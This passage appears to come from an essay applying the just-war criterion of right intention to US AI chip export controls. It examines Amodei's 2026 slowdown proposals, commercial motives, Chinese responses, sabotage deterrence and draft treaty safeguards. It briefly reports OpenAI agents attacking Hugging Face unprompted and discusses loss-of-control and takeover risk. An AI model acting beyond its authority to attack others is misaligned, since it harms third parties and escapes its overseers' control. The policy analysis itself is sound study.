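Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, centres his case for restrictions on accidents. In January 2026 he compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), he said AI companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

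By September, Amodei had decided that AI development had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

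He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to halt development. In the same essay, he asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against the theft of models and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

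The argument that links the slowdown to the restrictions runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies need more time than they now have to make their models safe.
2. If Chinese projects took the lead, they would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.
3. So companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.
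4. Restricting China's access to chips and models preserves or extends their lead.
5. So the restrictions give democracies more time to make AI safe.

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. If they slow down by a year, they will be three months behind. But if restrictions increase their lead to fifteen months, they can slow down by a year and still be three months ahead. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two", so on his own reasoning a lead of a few months would not be enough unless China slowed down as well.

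The second step combines different fears. A loss of control in a Chinese laboratory could harm people anywhere, including in China, so preventing it is a protective aim. Fear of Chinese military dominance is partly protective too, but a government that only wanted to remain the strongest would have the same fear. Amodei said he agreed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Bessent's department later wrote the November rule.

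Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country might lead in benchmarks but not in factories or drones, and an advantage in models may vanish with the next release. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could tempt China to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. If he is right, the restrictions could increase the risk of war even if they reduced the risk of accidents.

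The fifth step also depends on how companies use their lead. If restrictions put American companies six months further ahead but those companies keep developing at full speed, nobody gains time for safety research. The argument is therefore much stronger for chip restrictions as part of a slowdown than for chip restrictions alone. So far the United States has adopted restrictions without requiring its own companies to slow down.

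Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed American legislation with independent audits, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and rules on the pace of progress. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He summarised the last step of his earlier plan as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

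In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also backed three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now says the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, which would make China a weaker excuse for not pausing.

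### Anthropic's commercial interest

Restrictions on Chinese developers would also help Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The company was preparing to go public, and reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Limiting their developers' access to chips would probably weaken that competition.

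Amodei is partly open about this interest. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic asks for tighter controls on computing power so that democracies can secure a commanding lead in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution. A lead in distribution means more people use American models, which is hard to distinguish from commercial success.

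Anthropic has used similar language in Congress. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council before he joined the company, discussed in Senate testimony what it would take for American developers of frontier models to "remain dominant" (Chhabra, 2025).

However, Amodei had argued publicly for chip controls since at least January 2025, well before the share sale was close. Some of his current proposals, such as outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development, would constrain Anthropic more than its weaker competitors, and only the chip restrictions place the whole burden on others. He also says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

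### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). The introduction to his AI Action Plan had already called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump and Amodei therefore both want an American lead, but Amodei wants to use part of it for safety.

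Many in Congress want tighter controls than the administration has imposed. When the rule on remote access came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, complained that the administration's handling of chip exports had put both national security and America's "technology edge" at risk. Neither seems to have seen any tension between the two aims.

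China's government has long maintained that the real aim of the restrictions is to preserve the American lead. When BIS announced the controls in October 2022, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its technological hegemony. The Commerce Ministry responded similarly to Amodei's September essay, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan observes that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. But the Trump administration had licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell China chips that Amodei wanted to withhold, and Trump refused the slowdown Amodei asked for.

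The state-run Global Times gathered more specific criticism from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, objected that Amodei admits that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. The two proposals are compatible, since a government can restrict a rival's weapons and still negotiate with it about accidents. But Xiang has identified a practical problem, which is that a country that expects an agreement to keep it permanently behind has little reason to sign, unless it fears the technology more than staying behind.

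Chinese authorities describe some of the same dangers. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists the loss of human control over AI and its misuse to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China has also discouraged its companies from buying some American chips, because it wants them to rely on Chinese ones. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The United States still restricted remote access to its chips less than two months after the agreement.

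## Where AI restrictions resemble humanitarian intervention and where they differ

The dispute about right intention concerns armies crossing borders, while the American restrictions on AI are mostly licences, tariffs and conditions of sale. Arguments about Bengal or Kosovo apply here only if the restrictions share the features of humanitarian intervention that make the intervener's aims worth arguing about.

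### What the analogy has to preserve

Three features matter:

- a presumption against interfering, so that the intervener needs a justification;
- a protective reason strong enough to defeat that presumption;
- an intervener with a stake of its own.

Mixed motives are a problem for interference only when three conditions hold. First, there must be a presumption against interfering, because otherwise the act needs no justification that a bad aim could undermine. A woman who changes bakers out of spite, for example, owes the old baker no explanation. Second, there must be a protective reason to interfere, because without one the interference is wrong whatever the intervener wants. Third, the intervener must have something to gain, because otherwise there are no mixed motives to dispute.

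American officials have spoken openly about their own interest in keeping a lead in AI. The protective reason for restrictions is that a developer could lose control of its AI, or someone could use AI to kill huge numbers of people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. These estimates are little better than guesses, but such a catastrophe would also harm people outside the country where it began. If the estimates are even roughly right, the protective reason could outweigh a fairly strong presumption against restrictions.

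The presumption is the weak point, because a state is normally free not to sell its own goods unless it has promised to trade. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached a commerce treaty with Nicaragua, partly by declaring a general trade embargo. But the court did not regard the embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in other states' affairs.

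The American controls bind foreign companies as well as American ones. They cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and a Malaysian company that has already paid for its chips may need the US government's permission to rent them to a Chinese customer. A farmer may refuse to sell water to his neighbour, but he needs a better reason if he also makes every other farmer in the valley refuse. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer alesziegler compares AI chips to steel or oil, which both armies and civilians need, and notes that governments usually reserve oil embargoes for pariah states. The comparison is imperfect because the controls cover only the more powerful chips, but there is still some presumption against the restrictions, and it is strongest where they bind people outside the United States.

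### Less harm, but less certainty

The differences between AI restrictions and armed rescue affect both how easy a restriction is to justify and how closely we should examine the restricting state's aims. Sometimes a difference that makes a restriction easier to justify also gives us more reason to examine those aims.

Chip controls don't kill anyone directly, and a government can reverse them by granting a licence. Both facts make them much easier to justify than a war, and make it less serious if we misjudge the government's aims. But an intervening government loses lives and money in a war, which discourages governments from starting one on a flimsy pretext. A licensing rule costs a government very little, because chip companies bear most of the loss, so adopting one is weak evidence that the government really fears a catastrophe.

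The harm that AI restrictions aim to prevent is also only a possibility. Nardin and Roth would allow armed rescue only from a massacre that is under way or about to begin, and no current AI restriction would pass such a strict test of imminence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade, but a catastrophe might not follow.

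One reason to require that a threat be imminent before going to war is that waiting leaves time to try milder measures. Chip controls are among those measures, so this reason doesn't count against them. Another reason is that the evidence usually improves as the danger approaches. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so limits have to come before anyone trains such a system. They may be right, but Bush's officials argued similarly about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist.

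Large numbers make the problem worse. Suppose that a restriction lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the expected saving is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 lives

By this arithmetic almost any restriction is proportionate, even if the tenth of a point is made up. Reporters can check whether there are refugees and mass graves, but nobody can yet check whether a restriction prevented an extinction. A government can therefore use a forecast as a pretext more easily than it can use a massacre, so we have more reason to ask what else it wants.

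### Nobody to consent and no obvious end

In 1971 the Bengalis could ask India for help, but AI restrictions are supposed to protect everyone alive, and no government has asked them all whether they want that. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. But someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence may still object when one country stops another from building it.

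The same restriction holds Chinese citizens back and protects them. Pakistan's rulers could not speak for the Bengalis they were killing, but Beijing has much the same interest as its citizens in avoiding an AI accident, so its objection carries more weight and makes the restrictions harder to justify. Fewer people can also hold the United States to its stated purpose, because no rescued group can later say whether it kept its word.

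It is also unclear when the restrictions should end. An army that has stopped a massacre can leave once the victims are safe. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades.

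American officials have generally not tied the chip controls to any comparable condition. A state that benefits from its lead can always find some remaining danger, so the lack of an end point is another reason to look closely at its aims. alesziegler would make the controls explicitly conditional on China's refusal to join an international framework, just as governments explicitly tied sanctions on Russia to its aggression against Ukraine. China could then end the restrictions by joining.

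Humanitarian interventions can burden neighbouring countries, as happened to Macedonia when refugees arrived from Kosovo. AI restrictions burden third countries on purpose, because a chip that reaches Brazil or Thailand may be sent on to China. These countries also benefit from the protection, but that doesn't justify burdening them more than the protection requires. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, member countries could keep using AI chips under inspection, while exports to non-members would face a presumption of refusal. That burdens third countries less, because they could get chips by accepting the same rules as everyone else.

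### Restricting what one also builds

The United States is developing the same technology that it restricts abroad, and is ahead in it. If that technology is dangerous enough to justify the restrictions, the more advanced American work creates a greater danger of the same kind. India, by contrast, was not massacring Bengalis at home when it fought to stop the massacre in Dhaka in 1971.

A man who takes his neighbour's fireworks but sets off his own might say that he is more careful, or that one display is safer than two. Both claims can be true, but in the case of AI the first needs evidence about how American companies behave. The second assumes that taking the fireworks doesn't encourage the man to set off more of his own. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that strives to be first has an incentive to cut corners on safety. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance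 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Doing both lengthens the American lead but may not make AI any safer.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider what would happen if the American government raced to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of locking in a bad political order as high. These ratings are their own judgements, and their institute favours a halt. Even so, they show how a state could reduce one danger by restricting other developers while increasing the rest through its own projects.

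### Shared and positional interests

The last difference matters most because it changes how self-interest relates to protecting others. In the four wars, the people facing the worst abuse were foreigners, so the intervener's own interests were mostly separate from the aim of rescuing them. An AI catastrophe could kill Americans as well as Chinese people, so a government that restricts AI to save its own citizens may also save everyone else.

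We can call an interest shared if satisfying it for one country satisfies it for all, and positional if one country can satisfy it only by being ahead of another. Avoiding human extinction is a shared interest, while having the best AI is a positional one. No country can survive human extinction on its own, so each country's interest in avoiding it is tied to other countries' interests more closely than even India's interest in sending the refugees home was tied to the victims'. India could in principle have closed its border and left the Bengalis to the army.

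So a government's wish to protect itself doesn't count against a restriction, provided that the danger is one everyone faces. But its wish to stay ahead conflicts with the protective aim whenever a step that would make AI safer would also narrow its lead. For example, an American company might discover a way to keep AI systems under control and have to decide whether to share it with Chinese developers. A government that cared only about the shared interest would favour sharing the method, unless it also helped those developers build more dangerous systems, while one that cared only about its lead would want the method kept secret.

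A made-up example shows that the effect of a restriction depends on what the restricting country does at home. Suppose that American and Chinese projects each have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, that these chances are independent, and that restrictions would halve the Chinese figure to 3%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

- No restrictions: 1 − 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 11.6%
- Restrictions, with no change in American behaviour: 1 − 0.94 × 0.97 ≈ 8.8%
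- Restrictions, with American companies using their lead to slow down, which cuts their own risk to 2%: 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%
- Restrictions, with American companies racing to extend their lead, which raises their own risk to 10%: 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 12.7%

The restriction on China is the same in the last three cases. In the last one, it leaves everybody slightly worse off than no restriction would, although the United States is further ahead.

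A country can care about relative power without wanting to dominate others. It may want to keep up only so that nobody can dominate it, and two countries can both achieve that. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) distinguish threats to humanity as a whole from threats to a particular country's survival. Like Bauschard, they warn that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive lead. They add that the rival might do so even if such a lead turned out to be technically impossible.

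Their remedy is for the United States to convince other countries that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that carry heavy penalties if broken, or give up the ability to make such threats. They see serious difficulties with this, because any penalty may look small next to the gains from overwhelming power, and because officials change, and even the same officials may want more once they can have it. A government might thus restrict AI abroad for everyone's safety, sincerely intend to stop there, and form a different aim once it has that power.

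### From refusing chips to using force

Restrictions can become more forceful than a ban on sales. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, forecasts that great powers would forcibly stop a rival from trying to develop superintelligence alone, because they would fear for their survival if it succeeded (as explained in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As with nuclear deterrence, the threat, in this case of sabotage, might be enough to stop anyone from trying.

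Supporters of the strategy openly combine shared and positional aims. The Center for AI Safety recommends it both "to ensure U.S. leadership" and to secure a good future for the world. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says it is designed both "to maintain strategic advantage" and to prevent escalation. These aims are compatible only up to a point. If the threat of sabotage is mutual, China can use it to stop the United States from pulling too far ahead, so either side can keep an advantage only while the other tolerates it.

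Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because a rival that pursues total dominance is already being coercive. But a state can pursue dominance for years without attacking anyone, and the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack. If pursuing dominance were enough to justify self-defence, China might cite Trump's AI Action Plan as a reason to attack American data centres.

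Barnett and Scher think the standoff would stay stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could still sabotage it. They rate the risk of war as high. The lack of an end point also matters more once force is involved. As *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out, attacks of this kind can stop only when all parties have lost the capacity either to race or to attack.

Just-war conditions apply directly when a state destroys or damages things in another country without the consent of that country's government, or seriously threatens to. Someone who might die in a bombed data centre has the same claim against the attacker as someone who might die on a bombed bridge. Refusing to sell chips does none of these things, so just-war conditions apply to it only by analogy, though like any harmful policy it should still be necessary and proportionate. Secret interference that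 slows a computer project without physical damage is harder to classify. Walzer has suggested that force short of war needs its own principles, and those principles probably cover such interference.

Scher and colleagues propose rules for the most forceful measures. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the development of superintelligence everywhere. Article XII would allow any member to take "Protective Actions", which can include military action, against a state or other actor inside or outside the coalition. Its safeguards follow the traditional conditions for war quite closely:

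| Condition | Safeguard in the draft | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Credible evidence that an actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to | The development must be imminent, but the harm need not be |
| Legitimate authority | A council reviews each action | A member can act before the review |
| Right intention | No pretext for regime change, seizing territory or resources, or wider military aims | Commercial advantage is not on the list |
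| Prospect of success | No separate test | An action could fail after causing harm |
| Proportionality | Action must be necessary and proportionate, with limits on harm to civilians | The limits are subject to what the mission requires |
| Last resort | Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council come first | Emergencies are exempt |

It may not matter much that the article omits commercial advantage, because it also limits these actions strictly to preventing superintelligence. But commercial advantage is probably a more likely hidden aim here than annexing territory, so it would be sensible to name it.

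A member that acted would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, as soon as security allowed. The action would have to end if the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ceased. Other members could complain of misuse, and the council could call for sanctions if it found that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. These rules would protect against pretext better than a promise of good intentions. However, the United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could end up judging its own actions. The draft requires consensus for inspections and amendments, and if findings of misuse also required consensus, either country could block a finding against itself.

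Scher and colleagues justify such actions as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The fact that states attack technologies they fear does not show that they are entitled to. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had also defended as removing a future danger.

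Members of the coalition would have agreed to these rules beforehand, which makes action against them less like an intervention without consent. They could withdraw only with a year's notice, and could still be attacked afterwards if there were credible evidence that they were working on superintelligence. States that never joined would not have agreed to the rules, so the ordinary conditions for war apply in full to action against them, regardless of the treaty's terms.

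The draft also addresses the problem of an intervener that builds what it forbids. The agreement would ban every member, including the United States and China, from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and Scher and colleagues accept that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead". The United States would give up its interest in staying ahead for an interest it shares with other countries, which no American restriction has so far required. But it and China would still be privileged over the other members, since they would run the council and decide who could join it. Brazil or Indonesia might reasonably wonder whether the two had ended their race for everyone's safety or to stay jointly ahead of everyone else.

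## Applying the positions on right intention to AI restrictions

Just-war theorists do not appear to have applied right intention to AI restrictions in print. Any conclusion about export controls drawn from their views is therefore an extrapolation from arguments about war, and some of the theorists might reject it.

### How pure the aim has to be

If a restriction is just only when the state has no self-interested aim, hardly any AI restriction is just. Sullivan, who spoke for the administration that imposed the 2022 controls, wanted the largest lead he could get. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its mission includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", so any control it administers is suspect. Even a restriction meant only to save the state's own citizens from an AI disaster would be unjust, because that aim is self-interested too. This is hard to accept,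 since the same restriction would protect everyone else.

A defender of purity does better to rule out wrongful aims instead of selfish ones, as Hollis did for the Gulf War. We then have to ask whether wanting a lead in AI is wrongful. Hollis thought a state could pursue its own access to oil, but not on the assumption that it could secure this only by depriving others. A country can get ahead by training more engineers without depriving anyone, but cutting off a rival's chips does deprive the rival, so by her standard it needs some further reason. Selling more chatbots isn't a sufficient reason, though keeping weapons from a hostile army might be.

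The less strict requirement, that the protective aim be dominant, needs a way to rank aims, and the best way is to watch what a state does when its aims conflict. The decision to sell H200s to China doesn't tell us whether safety or the lead came first, though it looks like such a conflict. Sullivan, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes, complained that "we are literally handing away our advantage". If he was right, the sales gave up some of the lead as well as some safety. The sales suggest that officials either cared more about revenue or relations with Beijing than about safety or the lead, or agreed with Lutnick that sales would preserve the lead by keeping Chinese developers dependent.

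A better test of American motives would be an offer from China to let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories in return for enough chips to catch up. An American government that cared mainly about safety would at least consider it. Nobody has made such an offer, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the government cares more about safety or about staying ahead.

A government may also have no single ranking of motives. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bessent pushed for months for the action that became the November rule on remote access, while advisers who disliked commercial warfare and Trump's efforts to win over Xi Jinping slowed it. Defenders of the right intention requirement can reply that ICISS spoke of the primary purpose of an intervention, so they can ask what a measure is designed to do, regardless of who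 supported it and why.

The H200 licences show how this might work. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same chip to users in the United States. If American sales double, China may buy twice as many. A cap that fixes a ratio rather than an amount suits a state that wants to stay ahead better than one that thinks a certain quantity of computing power is dangerous in Chinese hands. A ratio is also reasonable if the concern is military uses such as drones and missiles, because the balance of forces is relative too. But it doesn't address accidents, because an AI system that escapes control in Beijing is no less dangerous if the United States has twice as many chips.

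### Aims that people in China could endorse

Grynaviski's test seems more useful here than either of these because it requires no ranking. The test is whether the people an intervention is supposed to help could endorse the motives behind it. If AI restrictions protect everyone, those people include the citizens of the restricted country.

Chinese citizens could endorse the aim of preventing an AI accident that would kill them too, but they could hardly endorse the American lead "as large as possible" that Amodei requested. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that his language echoes the Biden administration's. A column in the Jewish World Review reports that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. It concludes that persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not "another name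 for holding China back" is harder than convincing China of the risks. If so, the restrictions fail the test because of their strategic aim, since the protective aim already passes.

Military uses are more difficult, because a Chinese citizen who thinks her army defends her would not endorse a control that weakened only her army. The test is whether people could reasonably accept a restriction, which answers an American official who might object that it gives a veto to the people the restriction is meant to stop. A burglar can reasonably accept a law against burglary, because it protects his own house. Similarly, a Chinese citizen could accept limits on military AI that bound both countries. If the Chinese government refused such limits, it would have less reason to complain about one-sided ones.

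People in third countries could ask the United States the same question. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, but Morrison Foerster point out that it exempts buyers there with American headquarters or an American parent company. A Malaysian firm could accept that chips sometimes leak to China, but it might find it harder to accept that an American competitor in Malaysia can import them more easily. The United States can punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one, so the exemption has a protective reason as well as a commercial one.

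### What a lead is for

Someone who judges intentions but not motives has to decide what the restricting state is doing. When a state refuses a licence, we can describe it as preventing dangerous AI while also hoping to stay ahead, or we can describe the same refusal as keeping a lead while also hoping for safety.

The two descriptions of the Iraq war raised the same problem, and the answer there was to count everything the intervener planned to do to or for the people it claimed to help. For a chip control, that includes what the state plans to do with its lead. By this rule, two governments that refused the same licences would be doing different things if one did so to let its companies slow down and test their models and the other did so to let its companies race further ahead.

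Supporters of the controls have long claimed that a lead provides time. According to The Japan Times (2023), President Biden presented the 2022 controls partly as a chance for American industry to recover its competitiveness, but the Pentagon and the National Security Council had a "second agenda" of arms control. Without the chips, China might build AI weapons more slowly, which would give the White House and the world time to work out rules for them.

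Amodei's case for combining chip restrictions with a slowdown makes a similar claim about losing control of AI.

This reverses the order of Tesón's grand rationale for the Iraq war:

- Iraq: overthrow the tyrant, free the Iraqis, and so make the United States safer.
- AI: restrict chips, keep the lead, and so gain time to make AI safer for everyone.

In Tesón's account of the Iraq war, freeing the Iraqis was a means to a strategic end. Restrictions on foreign AI development are supposed to reverse this order, with a strategic lead serving as a means to everyone's safety. That final goal seems more admirable, but Tesón's order has a practical advantage. On his account, the United States could not get what it wanted until the Iraqis were free, so its own interest gave it a reason to finish the job. A state that seeks an AI lead to gain time gets the lead first. It can then stop, with everything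 a merely ambitious state would want, before it has made anyone safer.

The claim that a state intends to make AI safe depends on whether it has a plan for using the time its restrictions gain. If a town council raises a tax for flood defences but never draws up plans to build them, residents can reasonably conclude that it mainly wanted the money. The Biden administration had the beginnings of a plan. In 2023 it ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In 2024 it held talks on AI with China, and the two countries agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and neither president required American companies to slow down.

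Amodei's fuller plan includes embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but the American government, which issues the export licences, has taken up only parts of it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But Trump has rejected a slowdown, which is what the lead is supposed to make possible. Amodei's argument could justify chip controls imposed by a government that had adopted his whole plan, but it doesn't show that the present American government intends its controls to make AI safer.

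Demanding the plan beforehand may seem unfair, because a country that loses its lead may never recover it, but can decide later how to use a lead it keeps. This is a good reason to preserve a lead, but its strength depends on how likely the country is to use the lead for safety, which may become less likely as AI improves. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that military competition in AI has no finish line, that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards, and that a state would have to disable its competitor permanently to win in any lasting way. If that is right, a temporary lead is enough for a state that wants a year for safety work, but a state that wants dominance must try to make its lead permanent.

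The fundamental question in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a paper by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, is whether AI that builds its successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive advantage or have only gradual effects. If the advantage would be decisive, a leading country would be most tempted to press on when slowing down would matter most. A promise to slow down later is therefore weak evidence of a protective intention unless a law or an agreement makes it hard to break.

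### What supporters would have to prove if aims are irrelevant

On the irrelevance view, a chip control that a government adopts only to stay ahead may still be permissible, and one that it adopts out of pure concern for humanity may not be. Supporters of a control must show four things:

- danger: AI development in China creates a risk of serious harm beyond the risk from American development;
- effectiveness: the control reduces the total risk;
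- necessity: no less burdensome measure would reduce it as much;
- proportionality: the reduction in risk is worth the burdens.

Supporters of restrictions on Chinese AI need some reason to think that Chinese projects add to the risk that AI kills everyone. General predictions of that outcome are not enough, because they apply to American projects as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones internal for months. This is some support for the claim that Chinese projects add to the risk, although the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei came from an American company's agents.

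Effectiveness is easier to put into rough numbers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones by release date, and its author would add two months for the models that American companies hold back. It cites an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, of which Chinese companies recover about half by distillation. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the advantage would be worth:

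13 / 4 ≈ 3.25 months

Rhodium Group estimate that strict enforcement, together with an end to the H200 licences, would double the American advantage in total computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By the same arithmetic, this would add about three months to the lead. They also project the advantage in 2030 under strict and lenient policies:

| China's own chip production | Lenient policy | Strict policy | Difference in doublings | Extra lead from strict policy |
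|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | about 1.8 | about 5.7 months |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | about 0.7 | about 2.4 months |

The last two columns combine the two sources only crudely. The sources measure computing power differently, and the link between computing power and progress may change once AI does much of the research. Chinese developers would also recover some of the extra months through distillation. Still, the figures suggest that stricter controls would add a few months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. To gain that much time, he would also need his other measures, such as stopping distillation, and probably some restraint by China.

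The value of a month also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because the models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them for such risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the time that the controls gained in their first year was of little use for alignment research, and a few months now would be more useful. Officials could still have used the earlier time to write rules.

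ChinaTalk's main argument casts doubt on whether restrictions are necessary. Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. In that case, a government that wanted a modest slowdown would not need to tighten chip controls first. But the argument assumes that American companies keep their large advantage in computing power, which the existing controls help to maintain. It is therefore a stronger reason not to tighten the controls than to abolish them.

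Supporters can show that a control is proportionate with weaker evidence than a war would require, but they still have to weigh the harm to Chinese researchers working on harmless projects and to data centres in Malaysia, and the chance of retaliation. China can restrict its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use in precision-guided missiles and drones. Critics often add that the controls drive China to make its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this effort began long before the controls, so they can't be responsible for all of it, though losing access to the best foreign chips has probably made it more urgent.

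Each part of a restriction needs its own justification, just as each target in an armed rescue does. If one clause blocks access to dangerous models and another only protects American market share, the benefits of the first do not justify the second.

The view that intentions are irrelevant is least helpful where the facts are most uncertain. Whether Chinese development adds to the danger is largely a matter of judgement, and a government that benefits from a lead will be inclined to judge that it does. Defenders of the view can reply that we should then demand an independent estimate, not purer motives. That is sensible in principle, but few independent bodies have access to secret intelligence and unreleased models. Until they do, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the government's own estimate, and its aims are relevant to that decision.

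### Five tests of what a restriction is for

The evidence view suggests looking for choices that a state worried about dangerous AI would probably make differently from a state that only wanted to stay ahead. There are at least five:

1. **Scope:** does the restriction cover what is dangerous and leave out what is harmless?
2. **Developers at home:** does the state also limit its own companies?
3. **Price:** can anyone escape the restriction by offering the state something unrelated to safety?
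4. **End:** has the state said what would lead it to lift the restriction?
5. **Sharing:** does the state share safety methods, verification or other benefits with the countries it restricts?

The table applies these tests to three American measures and to a proposal by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. Their *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal.

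| Test | October 2022 controls | H200 licences, January 2026 | Remote access rule, November 2026 | Threat to throttle trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly fits: powerful chips, but for all uses | Partly fits: customer checks, but large approvals | Partly fits: spares recommender systems, but drops the control on model weights | Depends on which trade |
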